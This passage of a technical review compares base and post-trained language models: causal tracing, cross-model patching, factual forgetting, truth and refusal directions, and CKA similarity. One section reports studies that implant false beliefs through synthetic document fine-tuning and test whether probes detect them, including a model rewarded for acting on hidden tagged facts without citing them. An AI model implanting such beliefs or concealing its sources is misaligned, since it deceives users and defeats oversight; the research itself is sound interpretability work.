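The averaged maps describe how each model processes a type of sentence, so the two models could still handle individual facts in quite different places despite a correlation of 0.99 between their maps. If tuning moved the influential layer up for some cities and down for others, the average could stay almost the same.

Some of the agreement also follows from the design. The paired statements are identical up to the subject, so replacing an activation before that point changes nothing in any model. Replacing the activation at the last token of the final layer has a large effect in any model that can do the task, because that activation already determines the answer. Du and colleagues give no baseline for this built-in agreement. The correlation between the Llama and Mistral base models, for example, would show how much of the 0.99 comes from the task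 alone.

The rescaling also makes the maps more alike. Du and colleagues divided each model's range of average M values into 20 equal bins, set the lower ten to 0 and numbered the upper ten from 0.1 to 1. An invented example with five locations illustrates this. The first two rows give each location's effect as a percentage of the model's own range.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
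| Base model | 0 | 8 | 48 | 62 | 100 |
| Tuned model | 0 | 48 | 8 | 62 | 100 |
| Either model after rescaling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

Tuning has moved a medium-sized effect from C to B, and the correlation between the raw rows is 0.76. After rescaling, the rows are identical, so their correlation is 1. Because each model has its own scale, the maps also don't show whether the effects became stronger or weaker overall.

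The largest differences are harder to dismiss because a difference of 0.5 spans five bins, which means the effect at that location changed by at least a fifth of the model's range. On "smaller than" statements, both tuned Llama models differed from the base model by that much at the subject or object, where the content of the statement enters. The Instruct model's largest difference equalled or exceeded the SFT model's in every dataset. Preference training may explain this, but the two models also differ in their training data. Still, the maps support the coarse claim that tuning preserves the main route from a familiar fact to a true-or-false answer.

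### Patching between models

Two models can store a fact at the same layer and token but encode it differently, as in the rotated version of the earlier worked example. Du and colleagues tested for this by taking the replacement activation from the other model. In forward patching, the tuned model processes the Seattle statement and receives an activation that the base model computed for Paris. Backward patching swaps the two models' roles. The patch succeeds if M rises as it does when both activations come from one model.

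Forward patching almost always succeeded, but backward patching often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that the base model's representations of knowledge still work after post-training, but that post-training also develops new ones. They present these results as heat maps without success rates, so it is hard to judge how often backward patching failed.

A toy example shows how the asymmetry can arise. Suppose the base model encodes a true statement as (3, 0) and a false one as (−3, 0), and answers "TRUE" when the first number is above 2. The tuned model encodes them as (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and answers "TRUE" when the sum of the two numbers is above 2. The tuned model answers "TRUE" when given the base model's (3, 0), because the sum is 3, but the base model does not when given the tuned model's (1, 2), because the first number is 1. A base-model probe on the first number would still distinguish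 the tuned model's true and false statements, which fits Du and colleagues' separate finding that the base model's truth direction carries over to the tuned models.

The strict wrapper hypothesis predicts success in both directions, while thorough reshaping would lead to failure in both. Du and colleagues' results fit a tuned model that can still use the base model's encoding but no longer produces quite the same one.

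However, the new part may not concern facts. Activations near the end of the prompt encode how the model will answer as well as whether it classifies the statement as true. If tuning changed how the model prepares to output "TRUE", backward patching could fail there even if the encoding of the fact had not changed. Failures at the subject token would be better evidence of a new representation of the fact itself, so it would help to report separate success rates for the subject, the object and the last token.

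Prakash and colleagues had more success in the backward direction, from an arithmetic-tuned model to its base model. They transferred the outputs of a few attention heads with a known function, whereas Du and colleagues replaced the whole residual stream at one position. The whole stream also carries everything else that tuning changed there, and a base model may process the mixture poorly.

### Closed-book recall with matched prompts

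A prompt that names both Paris and France gives the model both halves of the fact, while a closed-book question gives it only one and requires it to recall the other from its weights. A model may recognize a fact when given both halves but fail to recall one half from the other. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with earlier findings that models trained on "A is B" often cannot answer the reverse question, so a fact can be stored in the weights but be retrievable from only one of its halves.

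Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, compared base and tuned versions of four models on closed-book facts. In their main probe, they asked for the areas of 100 places, such as lakes, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 5% of the reference. Both versions completed the same text, such as "The area of X is", and the tuned version also answered the question through its chat interface. Each model answered 8 to 12 times. The voted score is the share of places for which the most frequent answer was correct, and the ceiling is the share for which a correct answer appeared at least once.

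| Model | Base, completion: voted | Tuned, same completion: voted | Tuned, chat: voted | Base, completion: ceiling | Tuned, chat: ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The prompt format explains little of the gap, since the tuned models scored about the same in either format. The size of the loss depended heavily on the tuning run. Google's Gemma-3-27B lost 0.30 on the matched prompt, while Gemma-2-27B, the previous generation at the same size, lost 0.08. Every model's scores are somewhat inflated, because Khalil and Mourad chose each version's best wording using the same 100 places they used for scoring.

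They also ran a full question-answering system on 475 test items covering six kinds of fact. With everything except the weights held constant, the tuned versions of both Gemma 3 models scored 0.085 lower than the base versions on a scale from 0 to 1. Mistral-Nemo's score dropped by 0.016, and Gemma-2-27B's did not drop.

The loss seems to fall mainly on rare and exact facts. With Gemma-3-27B, the best chat system scored 0.62 on areas, compared with 0.82 for the base model's completion system. The scores were 0.16 and 0.32 on venue capacities, and 0.95 and 0.96 on which countries share a border. The two systems differ in method as well as in weights, so we can't use these figures to isolate the effect of tuning on each kind of fact. Still, facts as familiar as a country's neighbours survive almost unchanged, and those resemble the facts in Du and colleagues' datasets. Nobody has yet run causal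 tracing on the obscure numbers that the Gemma 3 models stopped producing.

### Forgotten, or only harder to get out

Khalil and Mourad infer from the lower ceiling that the tuned Gemma-3-27B "forgot facts it learned", but their data support only the weaker claim that it gives correct answers less often. If a model gives the right answer with a probability of 30%, that answer has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in ten samples. If tuning lowers the probability to 3%, the chance falls to 26%, even if the model has not deleted anything. The preference-training objective allows this kind of reweighting. Khalil and Mourad also compare the base model's completions with the tuned model's chat replies, and they do not separately count the replies in which the tuned model hedged or declined to give a number.

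In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues distinguish the facts a model encodes internally from those it expresses in its outputs. They found that models consistently encode more than they express, to varying degrees. In the extreme case, a model scored perfectly on the internal measure for a question but was very unlikely to generate the answer even once in repeated sampling. A model's failure to produce an answer, even after many samples, is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't encode the fact. To tell whether the tuned Gemma 3 models lost the areas or only stopped producing them, someone would have to apply an internal measure to both the base and tuned versions.

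Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, looked at losses question by question across almost 30 combinations of model and training. An unchanged average can hide a lot of forgetting, because a model may lose one fact and gain another. They therefore counted the multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it. Some of these flips come from lucky guesses. With accuracy a before training, accuracy b after it and k options per question, they estimate the share of lucky flips as

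(1 − a) / (k − 1) · (1 − b)

The first factor estimates how many of the early correct answers were guesses, and the second is the chance of a later error. With four options and a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, guessing explains right-to-wrong flips on 2% of all questions. If 12% of all questions flipped from right to wrong, the adjusted forgetting rate is 10%.

Instruction tuning of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models caused low to moderate forgetting by this measure. The losses were largest for questions about culture and general knowledge, and larger models forgot less. In mathematics, many answers changed from wrong to right. Harmon and colleagues attribute such gains largely to better use of existing knowledge, because base models often need a carefully built prompt to show what they can do.

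Harmon and colleagues inspected individual answers and found that some of the apparent forgetting was a change of format. Certain models specialised in code replied with a number where the test wanted the letter of an option, or put the answer inside a Python program. A mathematics model sometimes produced random text in several languages. They therefore warn that their measure can reflect a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has. The prompts also differed between base and tuned models, because the base models received worked examples to teach them the answer format. Khalil and Mourad's matched completions are better evidence that tuning itself can reduce recall, but Harmon and colleagues cover far more subjects and training methods.

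### What new facts do to old ones

Tuning can damage recall by teaching facts that the base model never learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned models on closed-book questions and varied the share of examples whose answers were new to the model. The models learned these examples much more slowly than examples that agreed with facts they had already learned. As they learned the new examples, their tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion. The researchers see this as support for the view that models acquire most facts in pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches them to use those facts more efficiently.

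That view is close to the wrapper hypothesis, but in the same experiment, learning new answers also made the models less reliable on questions outside the training examples, which a harmless wrapper would not do. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two possible explanations. One is that a model given an unfamiliar question may imitate the kind of response it learned to give for unfamiliar training examples. The other is that the newly learned answers may become more probable in all contexts, including those where they don't belong. In both cases, the old fact could remain in the weights while the model gives a different answer.

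### Replacing a fact with a falsehood

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) set out to overwrite facts in a model, which none of these other experiments tried to do. They started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been through post-training, and used synthetic document fine-tuning. For each falsehood, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles and textbook passages. They mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages and trained the model to predict the text, much as in pretraining.

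The 24 false claims ranged from plausible events after the model's training data ended to obvious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. After training, the model used most of the claims in tasks that did not mention them. When asked to write code for a smart oven, for example, it used the wrong temperature. It also defended most of the claims against a second model that argued for the truth over four turns. Training was less effective for the most obvious errors. The model trained on the false law of gravity applied it to physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

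Slocum and colleagues then trained a truth probe on the edited model's activations for general knowledge questions and applied it to each implanted claim and the fact it replaced. A claim passed only if the probe classified it as true and the original fact as false. Most implanted claims passed, but the most blatant ones failed. The probe could not simply have memorised the new claims, because it was trained on unrelated facts. For the claims that passed, tuning had changed the model's verdict as well as its assertion.

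But a system prompt that argued for the false claim often flipped the output of the same kind of probe, even though a prompt doesn't change the weights. When told to ignore what it had learned and reason from first principles, the prompted model gave up the false claim much more often than the fine-tuned one did. A truth probe evidently responds to what the model treats as true in the current context, which may be a stored belief or only a premise from the prompt. Distinguishing the two requires testing how the model behaves when the claim is challenged.

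Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test, looking for any direction that could expose implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 untouched ones. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, then tested them on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the plausible claims about events after the model's training data and three of the five about earlier events. Even the successful detections do not prove that the model still treated the claims as false. Slocum and colleagues found that one probe partly relied on how normal a statement seemed, and their synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

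They also tried to edit the facts with AlphaEdit, which directly changes the weights associated with a particular fact. It did poorly throughout, often changing one consequence of a fact without making the rest consistent. Du and colleagues suggest that developers could correct a fact in a base model and carry the edit over to its tuned version, which their forward patching makes plausible but does not test. Even if an edit transfers well, it may leave the model's beliefs about the fact inconsistent, as AlphaEdit often did.

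Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested implanted beliefs with a different tool, the Jacobian lens, which translates a middle-layer activation into the words it makes more likely at the output. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the lens output while Qwen3-8B processed text that treated a falsehood as true. The original model produced a clear signal. A model trained on 10,000 documents about one falsehood produced little signal for that claim but still produced one for other false claims. Although they had fitted the lens on the original model, the signal for other claims shows that the lens still worked after tuning and that training had changed the response to the implanted claim in particular.

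As a side effect, training on documents about a single falsehood made models worse at telling real entities from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking the models whether things were real or fictional and comparing the answers for 24 real entities with those for invented ones. The models' scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which do not measure this ability, barely changed.

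Stored beliefs can therefore change after pretraining, and if ordinary tuning mostly leaves them alone, the likely reason is that its influence on them is too weak. Training on tens of thousands of documents about one claim, with a loss that rewards predicting every word, has a much stronger influence than a handful of preference judgements on the same topic would. Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to reward a model for acting on false facts given in a special tag in the prompt, without citing the tag. Afterwards the lens detected almost no sign of falsity. But the model had already trained on documents about thousands of such facts and had stopped producing the signal before the rewards began, so the experiment does not show whether rewards alone would have changed what the model represented as true.

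## Truth and refusal directions in the same model pair

Tuning can preserve a model's stored facts and still change how the model represents statements as true or false. Du and colleagues tested for this by comparing truth directions in the Llama and Mistral models whose stored facts they had traced. They then used nearly the same method to study how the models refuse harmful requests. The base models' truth directions worked about as well in the tuned models as the tuned models' own directions did, but the base models' refusal directions worked in one tuned model and largely failed in the others.

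### Reading truth with the base model's probe

Du and colleagues used six sets of true and false statements, ranging in size from 164 to 1,496 statements. The sets covered cities and their countries, Spanish–English translations, the countries where inventors lived, classes of animals, symbols of chemical elements and assorted scientific facts. For each test, they computed the difference of means on five sets and tested the resulting probe on the sixth, so the probe could not score well by fitting one sentence pattern. In the Llama models, they took the activations from layer 12 of 32.

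The table compares a probe fitted on each tuned model with the base model's probe on the same activations. Scores are accuracies in per cent. The changes are in percentage points and come from the unrounded scores.

| Test set | Base model, own probe | SFT, own probe | SFT, base probe | Change | Instruct, own probe | Instruct, base probe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | +0.8 | 94.7 | 95.9 | +1.3 |
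| Translations | 97.2 | 98.5 | 98.9 | +0.4 | 95.2 | 98.9 | +3.8 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.1 | +1.2 | 88.7 | 92.2 | +3.5 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 96.0 | 95.6 | −0.4 | 98.8 | 96.5 | −2.3 |
| Element symbols | 92.0 | 94.9 | 97.0 | +2.2 | 96.2 | 95.1 | −1.1 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 77.6 | 77.7 | +0.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 | −1.6 |

For the Instruct model, switching to the base probe changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +3.8 points. The largest loss, on animal classes, was about four statements. In eight of the twelve comparisons, the base probe beat the tuned model's own probe. This can happen because both probes were tested on a topic they were not fitted on. Accuracy also depends far more on the topic than on which model the probe came from, since the base model's own accuracy ranges from 77% on scientific facts to 97% on animal classes.

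These scores would have shown some changes that an AUC would miss. The paper's probe formula does not subtract each model's average activation, so an offset like the one in the earlier worked example could have lowered the accuracy. Tuning apparently caused no large offset along this direction.

In Mistral, the change for the Instruct model ranged from −0.2 to +4.7 points. Du and colleagues also tried the Mistral SFT model, which had labelled most false negated translations "TRUE", but left it out because its performance on these datasets was no better than guessing. They do not specify whether the probes, the model's answers, or both failed. If probes fitted on that model failed, then tuning damaged its representation of truth, and leaving it out makes tuning seem to preserve such representations more reliably than it does.

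Tuned models inherit the truth direction from pretraining. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports results for four kinds of probe trained on the animal statements at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. Their AUCs were only 0.50 to 0.58 when the network had random weights, but all four reached 1.0 with the pretrained weights. The probes therefore needed something the network had learned. Consistent with this, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that wording alone predicts truth at close to chance on most of the standard datasets.

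### Steering truth with the base model's direction

Du and colleagues next steered the models as Marks and Tegmark had, applying the truth direction at layers 8 to 12 in Llama. They measured the model's answer as P("TRUE") − P("FALSE"), which runs from −1 to 1. For false statements, if the average is P before steering and P′ after it, the intervention effect is

(P′ − P) / (1 − P)

An effect of 0 means steering changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model became certain of the opposite answer. For false statements, if steering moves the average from −0.9 to 0.7, that is a change of 1.6 out of a possible 1.9, so the effect is 0.84. A mirrored formula applies to true statements. Marks and Tegmark's scale was more lenient, because a score of 1 required only the confidence the model normally shows.

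| Test set | Base model, own direction | SFT, own direction | SFT, base direction | Instruct, own direction | Instruct, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Translations | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Element symbols | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
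| Scientific facts | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base direction matched each tuned model's own direction to within 0.04, and to within 0.02 for Mistral Instruct. In one example, Llama Instruct classified "The city of Paris is in China" as false with certainty. Adding either its own direction or the base model's made it answer "TRUE" with 94% probability.

Steering tests whether the tuned model still uses the old encoding of truth, which a probe could read even if the model ignored it. Suppose tuning copies the encoding into a second number, so that true statements become (1, 1) and false ones (−1, −1), and the later layers now use only the second number. The base model's direction, (2, 0), would still separate the statements perfectly as a probe. But adding it to a false statement would give (1, −1), and the model would still answer "FALSE" because the second number has not changed.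 In the real models, steering did change the answer, so the later layers of the tuned models must still respond to the base model's direction.

The two tables also show that probe accuracy and steering effect measure different things. In the base model, cities had the second-lowest probe accuracy but the largest steering effect, and animal classes had the highest probe accuracy but the second-smallest steering effect.

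The two directions could differ slightly and still have matching effects. If the base direction had a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the tuned model's, adding it would still move activations along the tuned direction by 90% of its length, and the answers might hardly differ. Du and colleagues report high cosine similarities between the truth directions of all three Llama models, so a large rotation is unlikely.

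It is also unclear whether the direction encodes truth or the upcoming answer "TRUE". According to the paper's main text, the direction was learned at the end of a prompt with four labelled examples, where the model is about to answer. According to the appendix, it was learned from the bare statements, and the labelled examples were added later for the steering test. The direction more plausibly encodes truth if the appendix is right, because the model had no answer to give. If the main text is right, part of the transfer may only show that base and tuned models prepare to output "TRUE" in similar ways.

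All six sets contain plain facts that human raters would have little reason to dispute, so preference training put little pressure on how the model represents them. The result may not extend to every kind of falsehood, since *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that post-training separates sycophantic lying from other types of lying.

### Inducing refusal with each direction

To find each model's refusal direction, Du and colleagues averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions, subtracted the average for 128 harmless ones, and kept the difference at the layer and token position that worked best. They then added the direction to the activations for 100 harmless prompts and counted the replies that began with phrases such as "I can't" or "I am sorry". The last column of the table shows the base direction's effect as a share of the effect of the model's own direction.

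| Model | Refusals without steering | With own direction | With base direction | Share of own effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 0.01 | 0.59 | (the same) | |
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 8% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B chat | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 37% |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 10% |

The base direction is more than noise, because it made the Llama base model refuse 59% of the harmless prompts. Earlier work by Kissane and colleagues, cited by Du and colleagues, found that base models already refuse some harmful requests. But the base direction had almost no effect in Llama Instruct or Gemma Instruct, and its cosine similarity with the refusal directions of both tuned Llama models was very low.

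The truth comparison is slightly better controlled than the refusal comparison. For truth, all models received the same text, and the direction came from the same token position. For refusal, the tuned models received prompts in their official chat templates, while the base models received prompts in a template written for them. In Llama, the refusal direction also came from different positions, the fourth-last token in the base model and the last token in Instruct.

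*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that, even within a single model, adding an instruction to judge correctness can make the truth directions for factual recall nearly orthogonal to those found without it. Some of the low cosine for refusal may therefore come from differences between the prompts, but these are unlikely to explain the whole result. In Gemma, the base direction failed even though both directions came from the last token at layer 23 and the base model's template used turn markers much like those of the chat template.

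A low cosine also doesn't show whether two directions have the same effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that distinct refusal directions produced the same refusal rate, although the style of the refusals differed. Llama SFT seems to be a similar case, since the base direction has a low cosine with its own but still triggers refusal 85% of the time. In Llama Instruct, by contrast, the base direction has a low cosine and also fails when used to trigger refusal.

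Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions transfer only backward, from the tuned model to the base model. But their tables contain only forward tests, from base to tuned, and they rely on Kissane and colleagues for the claim that backward transfer works. They also suggest that truth probes can transfer in either direction, but they report no test of a tuned model's truth probe on base activations.

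### Before or after supervised fine-tuning

By the steering test alone, most of the change in refusal comes after SFT, because the base direction keeps 85% of its effect in the SFT model and 8% in Instruct. In their summary, Du and colleagues report only that forward transfer is limited, without mentioning this difference. In the appendix, they call the 85% figure abnormal and suggest that the SFT model may be easier to push into refusing, and that the DPO stage behind the Instruct model may have reduced this tendency.

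Two other measurements fit poorly with the idea that a new refusal direction appears only after SFT. The cosine similarity between the base and SFT models' refusal directions is already very low, and the SFT model's direction made Instruct refuse 98% of the harmless prompts, almost as many as Instruct's own direction did.

A toy example can reconcile these results. Suppose an activation has one number for how harmful a request is and another for how strongly the model is preparing to refuse, and that a harmless request gives (0, 0). The base model's direction is (3, 1), and both tuned models have the direction (3, 9), so the cosine between the two directions is 0.6. The SFT model refuses once the second number passes 0.5, and Instruct refuses once it passes 2. Adding the base direction to a harmless request's activation then triggers refusal in the SFT model but not in Instruct, while adding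 (3, 9) triggers it in both. In this example, SFT changes the direction, and Instruct differs from the SFT model only in having a higher threshold.

The first number is the same in all three toy models, so tuning has not changed how they represent harm. Real directions may contain a similar mixture, because the average difference between harmful and harmless requests includes both recognizing harm and preparing a reply. Zhao and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026), found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. The failure of the base refusal direction is therefore weak evidence that tuning changed what the model represents about the request, and a probe for harmful requests could still transfer. A model may also retain information that it refuses to give. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava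 and Holtzman, 2025) found that probes trained on base models sometimes predict what the tuned version declines to state.

The Llama comparison cannot show when the refusal direction forms, because the two tuned models learned from different data, and a difference in refusal examples could explain the result. Successive checkpoints of one model are better evidence. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) examines an OLMo series in which a working refusal direction is present by the SFT checkpoint, and the directions of later checkpoints stay closely aligned with it. At least in that series, preference training largely preserved the direction that SFT had established.

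### Three ways of training the same base models to refuse

Nguyen and colleagues compared training methods by tuning Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B themselves, making three versions of each. The first was trained with ordinary SFT on example answers. The second was also trained on written reasoning about whether each request was safe. The third was trained with ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers and, unlike DPO, needs no reference model. They applied preference training without a separate SFT stage before it, much as Lee and colleagues did with DPO on GPT-2.

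In all three model families, each method moved the refusal direction away from the starting model's and from those produced by the other two methods. The SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. In Gemma, for example, the cosine between them was 0.8 in the middle layers and fell only to 0.72 in the late ones. Nguyen and colleagues recomputed the directions on random subsets of their 256 prompt pairs and usually got cosines above 0.9, so the choice of prompts explains little of the difference. The exceptions were the tuned Qwen models, where the cosines dropped to between 0.7 and 0.8 in some earlier layers.

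Which parts of the network affected refusal also depended on the training method and the model. Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching to measure the effects of attention heads and MLP blocks. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect after ordinary SFT, and a single MLP block did after training with reasoning, while ORPO spread the effect over several MLP blocks. In Qwen, MLP blocks had the largest effects under all three methods.

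The size of the refusal direction in the middle and late layers showed a similar split. Nguyen and colleagues divided the direction's length by the average activation length at each layer, since activations tend to grow with depth. In Llama and Qwen, this relative size rose to a peak and then declined across the layers after SFT and ORPO training, but increased only gradually after training with reasoning. Gemma's ORPO version was an exception, with its largest values in the late layers.

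These results weaken the case that preference judgements caused the change in refusal. SFT moved the refusal direction without them, and adding reasoning to the example answers made more difference than replacing SFT with ORPO. But the two methods used different training data. SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO, which needs answer pairs, used a separate set of 11,179 prompts. Nguyen and colleagues also used the same random seed throughout, so it is unknown how much two SFT runs would differ by chance.

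Nguyen and colleagues call Qwen3-8B a base model, but it had probably already been through post-training, because they also describe it as a reasoning model whose thinking mode they had to switch on or off. The results for Llama and Gemma are therefore safer evidence of what happens to a base model.

### Concept vectors in Llama 2

An older and much rougher experiment suggests that refusal may be unusual among the behaviours that chat training targets. The forum post *Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat* covers traits such as sycophancy, agreeableness and power-seeking in Llama 2 7B and its RLHF-trained chat version. To get a vector for each trait, the post pairs each multiple-choice question with an answer that fits the trait and with one that does not, then averages the difference in activations at the answer.

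In the early layers, the base and chat vectors had a cosine near 1. The cosine then fell, but for some traits it climbed back to about 0.9 around layer 11 before a second decline. The early agreement is weak evidence that the models represent the traits similarly, because activations there still depend mostly on the words in the prompt. The recovery in the middle of the network suggests that both models arrived at a similar representation of the trait after processing the text differently. Du and colleagues cite a comparable result from Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found similar steering vectors for multiple-choice questions in the Llama 2 base and chat models.

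The difference from refusal may come from what the vectors measure. In the Llama 2 experiment, both answers were already in the text, so the vector had to capture how a sycophantic answer differs from another one. Truth directions also capture a property of a finished statement. A refusal direction also involves the reply the model is about to give, which chat training changes. This explanation fits the cosines, but the post includes no experiment that swaps vectors between the two models, so it provides no evidence about whether the chat model uses the base model's vectors.

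### Attention heads that stay informative after tuning

In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same attention heads carry information about truthfulness before and after further training. They gave each model a passage or an image, a question, and either a right answer or a hallucinated one. For every head, they trained a linear probe on its output at the last token of the answer. The head's Truth Score is the probe's accuracy on held-out examples. Two models agree if the same heads score high in both, which is a coarser test than comparing directions because the probes can point in different directions.

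One study compared Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with multimodal models built from them, which can process images as well as text. Within each family, the models' Truth Scores correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98. When the two models were scored on different datasets, Vicuna and its descendants correlated at 0.51 to 0.64. The unrelated Mistral-7B correlated with Vicuna at only 0.04 to 0.08. This low correlation makes the result more convincing, because if middle layers tended to score well in every model, Mistral would have correlated more strongly with Vicuna too.

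Choi and colleagues offer an explanation based on the models' weights. By their measure, attention-head weights differed on average by about 0.03 between Vicuna and its descendants and by about 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral. Rotating Vicuna's probe directions to fit Mistral's raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.31, so unrelated models may share some of this structure in different coordinates. The correlation was still far below the level within a family, as expected if the heads stay aligned because the models share a starting point.

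The study is only partly relevant to comparing base and tuned models. The Qwen family starts from a base model, but Vicuna is itself a chat model tuned from Llama, so results from its multimodal descendants show what survives further training. "Truth" also has a narrower meaning than in Du and colleagues' experiments, because an answer counts as truthful if it agrees with the supplied passage or image, whether or not the model remembers the fact.

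Choi and colleagues tested whether inherited scores are useful by using the base model's scores to amplify high-scoring heads in the tuned model and weaken the others. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 34.9% to 37.4% on a test of telling right answers from hallucinated ones, and scores from Llama 2 7B raised Vicuna's accuracy from 38.9% to 48.5%. But each question came with a randomly chosen right or hallucinated answer, so guessing would score about 50%. The improvements may therefore reflect a weaker bias towards one reply rather than better judgement, so the correlations between heads are more reliable evidence of inheritance.

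## How far each training stage moves the activations

The experiments on truth and refusal directions tracked one property at a time and mostly treated post-training as a single step. Other researchers have measured how far tuning moves a model's activations as a whole. Some took measurements after each training stage, which helps show which stage causes a change.

### Centred kernel alignment

The usual measure of overall similarity is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Researchers run n texts through two models and record one activation of d numbers per text at a given layer. This gives two matrices, X and Y, each with n rows and d columns. After subtracting the average from each column, they calculate

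CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Another calculation gives the same number. For each model, multiply every text's activation by every other text's, which produces an n-by-n table of how similar the model makes the texts. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. It equals 1 when both models arrange the texts in the same way relative to each other.

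Rotating all of a model's activations by the same rotation leaves those products unchanged, so CKA cannot detect a rotation. In the toy example below, the first number of each activation encodes truth and the second encodes the topic. The base model's truth direction is (4, 0), so its probe multiplies the first number by four. Tuning then swaps the two numbers.

| Statement | Base activation | Score | After the swap | Score |
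|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, about a city | (2, 1) | 8 | (1, 2) | 4 |
| True, about an animal | (2, −1) | 8 | (−1, 2) | −4 |
| False, about a city | (−2, 1) | −8 | (1, −2) | 4 |
| False, about an animal | (−2, −1) | −8 | (−1, −2) | −4 |

The probe's AUC falls from 1 to 0.5 because the probe now separates cities from animals. The swap doesn't change the products between activations, though; the product of the first two, for example, is still 3. The numerator of CKA, ‖YᵀX‖², is 272, and the two norms in the denominator are each √272, so CKA is exactly 1. A transferred probe therefore tests whether one property still lies along the same direction, which CKA doesn't measure because it compares the overall arrangement.

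CKA can also stay high when tuning erases a property, because high-variance directions dominate it. Suppose truth accounts for 1% of the variance in a model's activations and a single unrelated property accounts for the other 99%. If tuning erased only truth, CKA would be 99 / √(99² + 1²), or about 0.99995. If truth accounted for 5%, CKA would still be about 0.9986. Conversely, a large new feature for, say, the format of a reply would lower CKA without making a truth probe less accurate.

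### Mid-training and reinforcement learning on reasoning

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) used CKA to compare two stages of training for reasoning. They first mid-trained base models on about 27 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, code, scientific reasoning and chat data, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. Neither stage used preference judgements. To compute CKA, they ran 200 texts each from Wikipedia, general web pages and school mathematics problems through each checkpoint and averaged the activations over all the tokens in each text.

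The table gives each model's lowest reported CKA at any layer and the share of held-out mathematics problems each checkpoint solved.

| Model | Base and mid-trained: lowest CKA | Mid-trained and RL: lowest CKA | Solved: base | Solved: mid-trained | Solved: after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B | 0.63 | 0.9997 | 16.9% | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.9996 | 2.6% | 43.1% | 64.6% |
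| Nemotron-H 8B | 0.41 | 0.9993 | 66.6% | 61.6% | 83.0% |

By this measure, mid-training accounts for nearly all the change. At each layer, the base model is nearly equally similar to the mid-trained and final models. Mid-training had its largest effect at the final layer in Granite and at a late layer in Nemotron-H, both on mathematics problems. In Llama, the largest effect was at layer 29, on web text.

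Reinforcement learning raised Llama's score from 43.1% to 64.6% with a CKA of at least 0.9996, so changes too small for CKA to register can greatly affect a model's answers. Averaging over tokens makes such changes harder to see because it dilutes those at the last token, where the model prepares its reply. These results rule out a wholesale rearrangement of the activations during reinforcement learning, but some properties may still be represented differently afterward.

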